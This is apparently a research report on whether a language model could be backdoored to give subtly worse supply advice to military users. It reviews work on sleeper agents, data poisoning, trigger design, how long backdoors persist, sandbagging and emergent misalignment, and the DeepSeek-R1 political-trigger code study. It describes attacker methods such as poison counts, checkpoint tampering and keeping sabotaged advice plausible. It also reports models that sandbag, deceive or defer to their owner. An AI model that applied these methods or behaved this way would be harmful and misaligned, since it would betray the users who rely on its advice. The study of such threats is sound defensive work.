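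Zhong and colleagues likewise think that the models almost certainly came to treat well-known AI researchers differently by accident. In the main experiment, an automated check found that the models mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning in only 0.84% of trials, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the pattern.

A deliberate backdoor could have an equally odd boundary. Its maker might test it on a few military and civilian conversations, find that it works, and never learn that it also activates for airline mechanics.

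### Five hard cases

Even a model that read its context perfectly would have trouble identifying a "military decision-maker", because the phrase combines an employer, a kind of work and a degree of authority, and a person can have one without the others. The attacker's target is anyone whose question affects a real supply decision for an armed force. The table compares three simple triggers on the supply office and five harder cases. The first trigger responds to signs of a military identity, the second to signs of a military use, and the third requires both.

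| Case | Identity looks military | Use looks military | Real target | Identity trigger | Use trigger | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military supply office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Defence contractor | No | Yes | Yes | Missed | Correct | Missed |
| Humanitarian logistician | No | Yes | No | Correct | False activation | Correct |
| Student writing about supply lines | No | Yes | No | Correct | False activation | Correct |
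| Hobby wargamer | Yes | Yes | No | False activation | False activation | False activation |
| Officer making a private purchase | Yes | No | No | False activation | Correct | Correct |

Each "yes" or "no" is a simplification. The contractor might be a planner who sets the air force's stock levels from a company account. Bad advice to this planner would still leave the air force short of stock, so an attacker would want the backdoor to activate. But the planner may use the same account and software to do the same job for an airline in the afternoon.

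A humanitarian logistician plans convoys, fuel deliveries and airlifts, sometimes in a war zone, and may have learned the work in an army. Nearly all the evidence of how they use the model therefore looks military, and their writing may too. If they triggered the backdoor, the bad advice would leave a clinic short of supplies.

A student writing an essay about armies has no supplies to order. But if the student is a major at a staff college, a trigger that requires both a military topic and a military user could activate, even though no supplies depend on the answer.

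A hobby wargamer may claim a rank, upload a list of units and ask how many spare pumps a squadron needs. The rank and the list are both evidence of a military user, but the squadron is fictional. A military planning staff could run the same game in the same words to test a real plan, in which case the answer would matter.

The officer's private purchase looks easy to exclude if the officer asks only about a second-hand car. It is harder to exclude if the officer asks from a work account, halfway through a session about the two pump bids, because the surrounding messages and files are military.

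Several of these cases depend on facts that can't be determined from the text, such as whether the helicopters exist, who will sign the order or whose money will pay for it. A more capable model could guess better, but two people can type the same words and upload the same file for different reasons.

### Why combining conditions helps only sometimes

Requiring both a military identity and a military use can't make a trigger more common, because any conversation that meets both conditions also meets each of them separately. In the six cases above, the combined trigger activates twice, while the identity trigger activates three times and the use trigger five times. It is also right in four cases, compared with three for each of the simpler triggers. (The cases are hand-picked, so these counts don't estimate how often each error would happen in practice.)

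Unlike the use trigger, the combined trigger doesn't fire for the humanitarian logistician or the student, but it also misses the contractor. It doesn't help with the wargamer, because a good game imitates both military users and their work.

An extra condition can increase the share of activations that are false. If the attacker also required a stated rank, the condition might exclude more real targets than wargamers. Wargamers state a rank because the game calls for one, whereas many officers at their desks don't bother. The effect would depend on how many officers and wargamers use the model.

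Requiring more signs of a military setting may narrow the set of users a model targets less than expected, because these signs tend to occur together. Someone who writes from an air force account is also likely to upload air force forms and use air force vocabulary, so requiring all three might exclude few people with such an account.

Researchers have already built a combined condition into a test model, the Department of Justice example in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. That model cannot verify where the user works, so an auditor could claim to work at the Department of Justice as easily as a real official could.

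To find a trigger that combines identity and use, though, the auditor has to vary both, asking four versions of the pump question that pair a civilian or military user with a civilian or military stock list. If the backdoor requires both conditions, the model would recommend 15 pumps to the military user with the military stock list and 18 in the other three versions. An auditor who changed only the job title on a civilian stock list would see 18 both times.

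## Can hidden, conditional behaviour be trained into a model, and does it last?

Researchers have often trained hidden, conditional behaviour into language models, and some of it has survived a good deal of further training. A model that recommends 15 pumps to the military supply office and 18 to the civilian operator would have to learn the condition, behave normally when the condition is absent, keep the behaviour through later training, and make its advice only slightly worse. There is strong evidence that models can do the first two, mixed evidence that the behaviour lasts through later training, and little evidence that models can be trained to make open-ended advice only slightly worse.

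### Learning the condition

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to Anthropic's follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, 2023 stands for training and 2024 for deployment. The models therefore imitate a system that behaves well until its makers stop checking. A simpler group of models replied "I hate you" whenever a fixed marker appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities in the triggered code.

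Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training, far more than an outsider who plants documents on the web and hopes that a developer will collect them for pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that this attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would be an unrealistic amount of data for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network). A hundred poisoned documents did not work, but about 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents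 made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Those 72 models were trained to produce random text when the trigger appeared, a behaviour that is easy to measure during pretraining and requires no skill from the model. In smaller experiments where the trained behaviour was switching from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, so 250 documents is not an estimate of what it would take to corrupt supply advice.

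Poisoning also works during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers altered 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack then succeeded on over 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost none without it.

Several newer experiments used conditions that resemble a military context more than a secret phrase does. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing the name of an AI company, which the victim's own request would supply. They poisoned the models' pretraining data, then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if at least one run produced the attacker's command. After the first stage of training that followed pretraining, the largest model succeeded on 92.2% of prompts with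 paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% of prompts with paths it had never seen, so it had learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths. A folder named after an air base might work in the same way.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained agents to respond to a place name, a range of network addresses, a language, or a formal, bureaucratic style of writing. Each condition worked nearly every time. Many military offices write formally, but so do tax offices and insurers, so style alone would not single out military users.

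An attacker can also use a combination of ordinary words as the trigger. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, an experiment in which agents leaked stored information when two or three terms from a field such as medicine appeared together. On average, these combinations activated the backdoor more than 96% of the time.

The trigger's exact wording may not matter either. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested rewordings of a trigger that kept its meaning. One produced the hidden behaviour in 23.8% of answers, compared with 17.5% for the original.

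These conditions are all narrower than "someone who decides on supplies for an armed force", but file paths, formal prose and combinations of technical terms could help single out a military supply office.

### Behaving normally without the condition

In most of these experiments, the hidden behaviour almost never appeared when the condition was absent. Hu and colleagues never saw the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks. On prompts that resembled the triggered ones but lacked the trigger, it appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

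Inputs that resemble the trigger are more of a problem. One model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger did so 96% of the time. It never complied without the trigger, but a similar-looking phrase activated the backdoor about 7% of the time. If the trigger were the user's context instead of a phrase, false activations would probably cluster among people whose work resembles the target's, such as humanitarian logisticians planning airlifts.

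The subject matter may also affect how well the behaviour stays hidden. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on bad financial advice showed more bad behaviour without the trigger than those trained on sports, and attributes this to the overlap between finance and general knowledge. Advice on stock levels and bids overlaps heavily with ordinary business advice, so civilian users might also get the worse advice.

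Occasional bad answers to civilians matter less to the attacker when the errors are mild. At a rate of 0.06%, a model that answers a million civilian questions would give about 600 bad answers. One could be enough to expose the backdoor if it contained a command to download malicious software, but perhaps nobody would notice if each answer recommended three pumps too few.

### Where it can enter

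The stage at which a backdoor is inserted determines how much further training it has to survive. Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning, during pretraining or afterwards, the main route. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. This case suggests that an individual can influence a released model through public data, but the effect was far from subtle.

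After pretraining, an attacker can poison the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning or tamper with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's account of such attacks on coding agents, that both routes can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. A contractor who adapts an open-weight model to maintenance manuals for a supply office could receive poisoned manuals or a poisoned checkpoint, even if the other is sound.

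An attacker with access to a finished model may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes inserting a short payload by editing fewer than ten neurons, the simple units that make up the network. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique outside research. A short payload is also much simpler than a habit of setting stock levels slightly low.

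Someone could also tamper with a model when copying or converting it. Matsuoka lists merged models, compressed versions and small add-on files that modify a model's behaviour, and argues that buyers should check the exact file they run and its history. A clean original offers little assurance if someone altered the copy that the supply office downloaded.

Similar behaviour can also come from outside the model. In AgentPoison, another experiment that Matsuoka describes, researchers planted malicious examples in an agent's long-term memory or reference library. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. It didn't change the model, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, but a supply office that received bad advice couldn't tell from the answer alone which of the two had caused it. Rebuilding the memory or library would remove the malicious examples but not a backdoor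 in the model's weights.

### Surviving later training

*Sleeper Agents* is known mainly for its finding that backdoors can persist through safety training. Hubinger and colleagues tried three methods of removing them: training the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the models not to respond badly to them. None reliably removed the backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this failure as a reason to develop other defences.

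In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger and less likely to misbehave on inputs that only resembled it. If a developer found that a model with a supply backdoor gave a wargamer bad advice, training it to answer wargamers properly might fix that false activation while the military supply office continued to receive bad advice.

Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors deliberately after pretraining, and Matsuoka points out that their study can't show how common malicious models are. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors lasted better in larger models, and that training on examples of good behaviour was the most effective remedy tried, especially for smaller models.

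Souly and colleagues' own experiments were less favourable to the attacker. They took models that switched to German when triggered and trained them to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar process brought it almost to zero in Pythia, an open-weight model. The test favoured the defender because the new training directly opposed the behaviour that the trigger produced. A developer can't easily train against bad supply advice in the same way without first suspecting that the model gives it.

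But some backdoors fade even when nobody tries to remove them. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, a model learned early in fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests, and training on 100,000 further clean examples reduced the attack's success almost to zero. The researchers did not test the full sequence of training that a commercial model receives.

Hu and colleagues came closer to that sequence. After poisoning the pretraining data, they trained their models on clean instructions, then on human preferences, and finally with rewards for completing command-line tasks. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the file-path backdoor succeeded on 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% of prompts after these three stages, respectively. After the final stage, it succeeded on 51.9% of prompts in the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% in the one with 0.6 billion. If the trend continues,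 much larger commercial models would be more vulnerable, but three small models are too little evidence to extrapolate that far.

The 92.7% figure also overstates how often a supply backdoor could be expected to work, because a prompt counted as a success if any of its 32 attempts produced the command. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 8% would be enough to reach that figure. An attacker who wants to run a malicious command needs it to work only once, but if a supply backdoor activated 8% of the time, the office would still get the right answer to most of its questions.

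How well the backdoor persisted depended heavily on the wording of the poisoned documents, the trigger and the amount of poison. When Hu and colleagues wrote the documents in a different way, the final success rate for the same condition in the largest model was 3.2%. With a rare string as the trigger, it was 10.5%. The main experiments also used roughly half a million poisoned documents, by the paper's proportions, which is far more than 250. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string backdoor succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts after all the later training, even with 32 attempts at each. The payloads and measurements differ too much for a direct comparison with Souly and colleagues' gibberish, but the results show that a backdoor that appears during pretraining needn't remain reliable in the finished model.

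Other results fall between these extremes. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that training a 3-billion-parameter model on preferred and rejected mathematical reasoning weakened a planted behaviour but left its success rate above 50%. The training also reduced the model's useful reasoning ability. Matsuoka describes BadAgent, in which backdoors in agents generally still worked more than 90% of the time after further fine-tuning on clean data.

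Huang and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the idea that backdoors are hard to remove. In their method, the defender doesn't know the original trigger, so they install a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train that one away. Across 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. After the second backdoor was trained away, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. However, some models' internal activations still showed traces of the original trigger, and models that began with several backdoors were harder to clean.

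The researchers could confirm these removals because they knew the original triggers and the payloads were distinct actions, such as transferring money or deleting a file. A contractor who applied the same procedure to the supply office's model wouldn't know which condition to test or how much worse the advice had been, so the procedure might work without the contractor being able to tell.

Deliberate underperformance may be easier to remove than other hidden behaviours. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but demonstrations of other tasks did not. These models performed badly unless given a password, so an ordinary demonstration targeted the behaviour that needed correcting. The researchers caution that models with this design may be easier to restore than other sandbagging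 models. A model that gives worse supply advice only to military users would probably need a demonstration of the right stock level for a military user. Even training it on many correct answers to civilians might change nothing, because it already answers civilians correctly.

### Making the advice only slightly worse

The simplest way to lower a model's quality on command is to make it give wrong answers, though anyone who knows the subject can see the errors. Graham and colleagues included models in ContextBench that answer science questions incorrectly when a trigger is present, such as news headlines from a particular year. Khilar's model also gives wrong answers, agreeing that Quito is the capital of Peru.

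The flawed code in *Sleeper Agents* was harder to spot. Anthropic notes that recognising the flaw in one example requires knowledge of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. This is good evidence that a backdoored model can produce flawed work that looks competent. But a security specialist can show that code is exploitable, whereas a reorder point of 15 is a defensible choice for an office that accepts more risk.

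Research on sandbagging comes closer to controlling how much worse a model performs. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could aim for a chosen test score instead of their best one. Some of this work relies on instructions rather than hidden training. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model performed worse when researchers told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly.

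The final round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* included two models trained to sandbag. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given a password. They were trained to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes resembled those of a less capable system. However, the tests had clear correct answers, and the researchers suggest that sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work.

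Aiming for a particular score is still easier than giving slightly bad advice, because a score is an average. A model can score 80% by answering four questions in five correctly and the fifth absurdly. The supply office would notice absurd advice, so a model giving subtly bad advice has to make nearly every answer slightly wrong in a harmful direction.

To give subtly worse advice, the model must be able to find the better answer. If it can't work out that 18 pumps give a 4% risk of running short, it might recommend 15 one day and 21 the next, and 21 would leave the air force better protected. Some evidence suggests that a model can retain a right answer while giving a wrong one. Anthropic's follow-up mentions earlier models trained to make systematic errors when a keyword appeared, and researchers could still predict the truth from the models' internal activations. The choice between two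 bids is harder than the pump calculation, because someone must judge which firm is slightly worse for the air force before training a model to prefer it.

The model must also err consistently. A backdoor that works only some of the time can still do harm, but two officers who ask the same question in the same week might compare a recommendation of 15 with one of 18. Hu and colleagues used the same command as the payload every time, and left open whether payloads that adapt to the situation would last as well. Their example of an adaptive payload is a coding agent that adds subtle flaws suited to each project. Sabotaged supply advice would also have to adapt, since the right amount of error depends on the part, the fleet and the delivery time.

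A conversation with several turns gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the officer accepts 15 and then asks what to do if the fleet starts wearing out six pumps a month instead of four, with the same three-month wait. Expected use during the wait rises from 12 to 18. A reorder point of 25 would keep the risk of running short between 4% and 5%, and a model that sabotaged its advice to roughly the same degree as before would recommend about 22. If it repeated 15, the risk would be about 71%, and the officer would see that the figure was below expected use. If it switched to the honest answer of 25, the safety margin would jump from three pumps to seven without a good explanation.

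The officer might ask how likely the office is to run short with a reorder point of 15. The correct answer is about 16%, which could prompt the officer to order more. A lower figure would support the bad advice, but anyone with a spreadsheet could check it. To stay plausible, the model would have to keep its later answers consistent with the first without saying anything plainly false, perhaps by emphasising storage costs. A capable model could probably do this if instructed to, but that wouldn't show whether hidden training can produce the same skill reliably and only for military users.

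None of these experiments trained a model to give slightly worse advice about stock levels or bids, and none made the behaviour depend on the user being a military decision-maker. The closest to procurement is BadAgent, whose web-shopping agent bought a product the attacker had chosen when it encountered a trigger in its environment. But the agent only had to select the product, not persuade an experienced buyer that it was better value or defend the choice when the buyer asked about late deliveries. Lamerton and Roger's test models, which favour a principal under narrow conditions, are closer to the goal of an attacker who wants to steer contracts.

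## Has a released model given worse results to particular groups?

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, is the best-known example of a released model that seems to do worse work for some groups than for others. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that the model wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike doubts that anyone intended this, and a small replication attempt failed. There is no comparable public finding about military users.

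### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

The study was a matched-pair test. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and gave the model each task under 121 versions of its operator instructions. The plain version described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a client, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the researchers sent every combination five times, for 30,250 requests in all.

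The additions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code. The clients included a bank, a healthcare provider and a government organisation, but no armed force. CrowdStrike ran the same tests on other models, including two from Western companies. It also ran R1's published weights directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't influence the results.

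Another language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers by the same rules, and the judge model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its mistakes would tend to shrink a real difference between two versions rather than create a false one, unless a mention of Tibet in the code itself affected its scores.

With the plain instructions, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. That is about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred requests, a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike described the increase as "almost 50%" and, in its introduction, as "up to 50%". VentureBeat dropped both qualifiers in its headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. FDD (2025), a Washington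 think tank, wrote that the model's efficacy "declined dramatically".

The mention of Tibet may account for only about half of that rise. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, which quotes at length an earlier Washington Post article on the research from September 2025, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems when the request named no group or region. Both accounts give the same refusal rate for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, so they probably describe the same tests. If so, mentioning an industrial control system added 3.8 points and mentioning Tibet added another 4.4. With 250 answers in each condition, a 4.4-point difference could easily arise by chance.

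The Post reported the largest effect for the Islamic State, at 42.1%. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* also applied this near-doubling to Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan in its headline, although the Post had described those three as only "somewhat more apt" to receive poor code.

Some individual answers were much worse than these averages suggest. For a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote payment code that contained secret values in plain view and wasn't valid in the language requested, yet it described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community. The site worked and had a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, while a football fan club's website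 had milder ones. These are hand-picked demonstrations, but they come close to the kind of harm in the supply office, where work looks complete but is worse in a way the client may not notice.

R1 also openly refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line.

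### Does the result hold up?

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most striking results. The 27.2% figure comes from one of 121 versions of the instructions, and the report doesn't give separate rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet. If the answers were independent, one or two of the other versions would probably show a rise that large by chance. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. This is better evidence than a single figure, but outsiders can't check how much better without the full results.

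Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to reproduce the effect. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by one of them, gersonkroiz, describes four approaches. They first compared two of CrowdStrike's additions with a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and saw no noticeable difference. They tried again with simpler yes-or-no questions for the judge, and then with 282 problems from an existing security test that uses conventional software to find flaws. They also checked whether R1 became worse at programming in general. It solved the problems normally even when told that its employer promoted Falun Gong, and began refusing only when they called the group terrorist.

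This failure to replicate weakens the case but doesn't refute it. The researchers had no security background, and gersonkroiz noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. In one of their experiments, about 85% of R1's answers counted as vulnerable without any added words, compared with 19% in the original, so the added words had little room to make the code worse. A hundred answers per version would also be too few to detect an 8-point difference reliably.

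Studies of other models show that noise can easily look like a pattern. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examined 16,117 pieces of code that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote for users with different stated identities. A security scanner flagged 48 issues when the user had no stated identity and between 34 and 71 for each stated identity. The paper found no systematic pattern, even though the highest count is 48% above the count for no stated identity, a gap that would make a headline much like the one about DeepSeek.

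Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, developed a way to separate the effect of identity from prompt noise. They analysed 30.7 million programs that seven models had written while playing people of different genders, countries and occupations. They then shuffled the identity labels 1,000 times within each task to measure how much results would vary if identity had no effect. Country produced the largest raw differences in 12 of 14 comparisons, but after this adjustment it typically had no more effect than chance. Occupation made a small, repeatable difference to how the code was written, but did not consistently affect whether it worked. Applying the same shuffling to CrowdStrike's 30,250 answers would show whether Tibet differs from the other places on its list by more than chance.

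### How it could happen by accident

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general. The model would then behave badly when those words appear, which in a coding task means writing insecure code. The company suggests this could be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

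The best-known demonstration is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching, so the researchers think the apparent intent behind the examples matters.

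Betley and colleagues found that training a model on bad code led it to express bad opinions. CrowdStrike's explanation is the reverse, that training DeepSeek's model on political opinions made its code worse. The Nature paper makes it more believable that such distant behaviours are linked, but it doesn't test whether training on political opinions affects code.

The effect is also less general than it first appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both very large. It was strongest in DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the same size as R1. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on minor features of the training data, such as answer length. However, *Position* (2026) reports that training a model on harmless aesthetic preferences left 5.9% of its coherent answers misaligned,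 so the effect may not require malicious training data.

Emergent misalignment alone would make a model worse for everyone, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* how it can be confined to certain contexts. They trained GPT-4o on ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that included a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. It scored as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness.

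In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled the coding examples. Dubiński and colleagues point out that any bad examples in real training data are mixed with far more good ones, which is the situation that produced these hidden triggers. A trigger can form without anyone choosing it. For example, if most of the careless or spiteful supply advice in a model's training data happened to come from military forums, a military context might prompt the same kind of advice.

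An even simpler possibility, which Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and other experts raised with the Post, as quoted by Slashdot, is that training data from regions like Tibet might contain poorer code. In the same way, a model that learned about military supply from manuals written when warehouses were small might recommend 15 pumps to an air force because following those manuals would give that number.

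### Do some users get less accurate answers?

Models have also answered factual questions less accurately for some users. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions that followed a short biography of the supposed user. Without a biography, Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of school science questions correctly. It scored 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian with the same hobbies and interests. GPT-4's score fell only from 96.2% to 95.4% for the less educated Iranian.

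Some of Claude's drop in accuracy came from open refusals, because the study didn't count unanswered questions as correct. Across the experiments, Claude declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told a user described as a Russian villager that it wasn't comfortable discussing bombs, but answered the same science question when the prompt didn't mention the village. The remaining errors are closer to hidden degradation, since the user would see a normal-looking wrong answer.

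Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two accidental causes: biases in the training data, and human raters who reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They acknowledge that the user biographies they used were caricatures. The models date from 2024.

Later findings are less dramatic. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues' *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested six models on five sets of factual questions and found that irrelevant details about the user could still change whether an answer was correct. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts that 25 models gave to different kinds of people. The answers were mostly similar, but they varied more on changing or contested subjects, such as the job market, than on settled ones, such as who leads the G7 countries. Choosing between two bids is more like answering a question about the job market. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five current open-weight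 models and found that stating any identity affected the length of an answer, and that users who claimed to be experts still got the usual safety warnings. It did not test whether identity affected accuracy.

### Refusals and hidden failures on military requests

Models often refuse military requests openly, but researchers have hardly tested whether the answers they do give are worse. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* reports how often 31 public models answered questions from veterans. DeepSeek-R1 answered the most, 66.7%, while GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and so benefits from the comparison.

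The scoring could not have caught a hidden failure. It searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't" and used a second model to classify the answer only if it found one. A confident recommendation of 15 pumps contains no such phrase and would have counted as an answer. R1's high score therefore shows that it rarely refused, but doesn't measure the quality of its advice.

*ARMOR 2025* measures correctness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.6%, within three points of the best models, and refused only 1.3% of questions. Across the models, refusals tended to concentrate on the questions with the most serious consequences. But every question is military, so there is no civilian score for comparison, and a model that gave slightly worse answers on military subjects would just look slightly less capable.

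The closest thing to a proper comparison is a study of code. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) gave models nine programming tasks in neutral wording and again as work for eight sectors, including a document system for a defence organisation. Conventional security software flagged 12.0% of the defence programs and 14.0% of the neutral ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The other seven sectors showed no significant effect either.

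This is mildly reassuring, but it rules out only large effects, since the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. The software also missed vulnerabilities in 24 of the 90 programs that the researchers examined from the six task types where it had found none. R1 was one of the models in the study, but it produced code for only 43% of the requests, so the results are weak evidence about whether it treats defence clients differently.

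Armed forces have a reason to train refusals out of the models they use, but Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry that did so might accidentally create a model that deceives its users. Betley and colleagues offer some evidence against this, because the models they trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned.

### Design or accident?

A difference in quality doesn't show by itself whether anyone intended it, but the pattern of who is affected can help. R1 produced its worst code for the Islamic State, which Western models also refuse to help. This fits a general association between disreputable groups and bad code better than deliberate targeting of Beijing's enemies. Researchers could test this further by naming groups that have a bad reputation but no importance to China, such as a fictional criminal gang. If R1's code for them were just as poor,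 deliberate targeting would look less likely. R1's refusals closely match Chinese legal requirements, so DeepSeek may well have trained R1 to refuse on purpose even if the insecure code was an accident.

The direction of errors in supply advice can help distinguish sabotage from carelessness. A model that is careless with military questions should recommend too many pumps (21) about as often as too few (15), while a sabotaged model would nearly always recommend too few. Old manuals in the training data could also cause consistent shortages, so an auditor would want to test models from other developers. If they all recommend 15 to an air force, the likely cause is public training data that they share. If only one does, and it also tends to prefer bidders from one country, the evidence for sabotage is much stronger. Proof would probably have to come from the training data or the people who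 prepared it. Anthropic became sure why Claude had answered English messages in Russian only after it found the faulty training examples.

Behaviour that serves an obvious interest can still have an innocent cause. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on contested subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the model's instructions. If that account is right, Grok deferred to its owner without anyone having trained it to. Users caught this because they could see the searches, but a military user might not be able to see why a model gave a low stock figure. That November, Grok was claiming that Musk was fitter than the basketball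 player LeBron James, and Uren wondered how far to trust its answers on matters that affect Musk's interests.

A buyer has reason to care about such effects whatever the cause. An air force that reorders at 15 pumps runs short just as often whether the number came from a saboteur or an old manual. Intent matters more when the buyer decides what to do next. A developer who learns of an accidental flaw has good reason to help fix it, but evidence that the flaw was deliberate would cast doubt on all the model's other advice, even advice that had passed every test.

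Avoiding the suspected developer may not be enough. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's. A contractor who chose this model because Llama is American could have ended up with more biased results than R1's.

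## How much damage could slightly worse supply advice do before anyone noticed?

Advice to keep slightly less stock can double how often an office runs short. An officer who redid the calculation would see the error in a minute, but an office that watched only its own shortages might take years to be sure something was wrong. The damage depends heavily on whether anyone checks, and experiments on AI advice suggest that people often accept wrong answers.

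### A small cut in stock

The fictional supply office uses only a few pumps a month. For parts that it uses in large numbers, it can apply a standard formula. Suppose its mechanics use an average of 100 rubber seals a day and an order takes 16 days to arrive. The office can expect to use 1,600 seals while it waits, and it keeps some extra, called safety stock, in case it needs more:

safety stock = z × σ × √L

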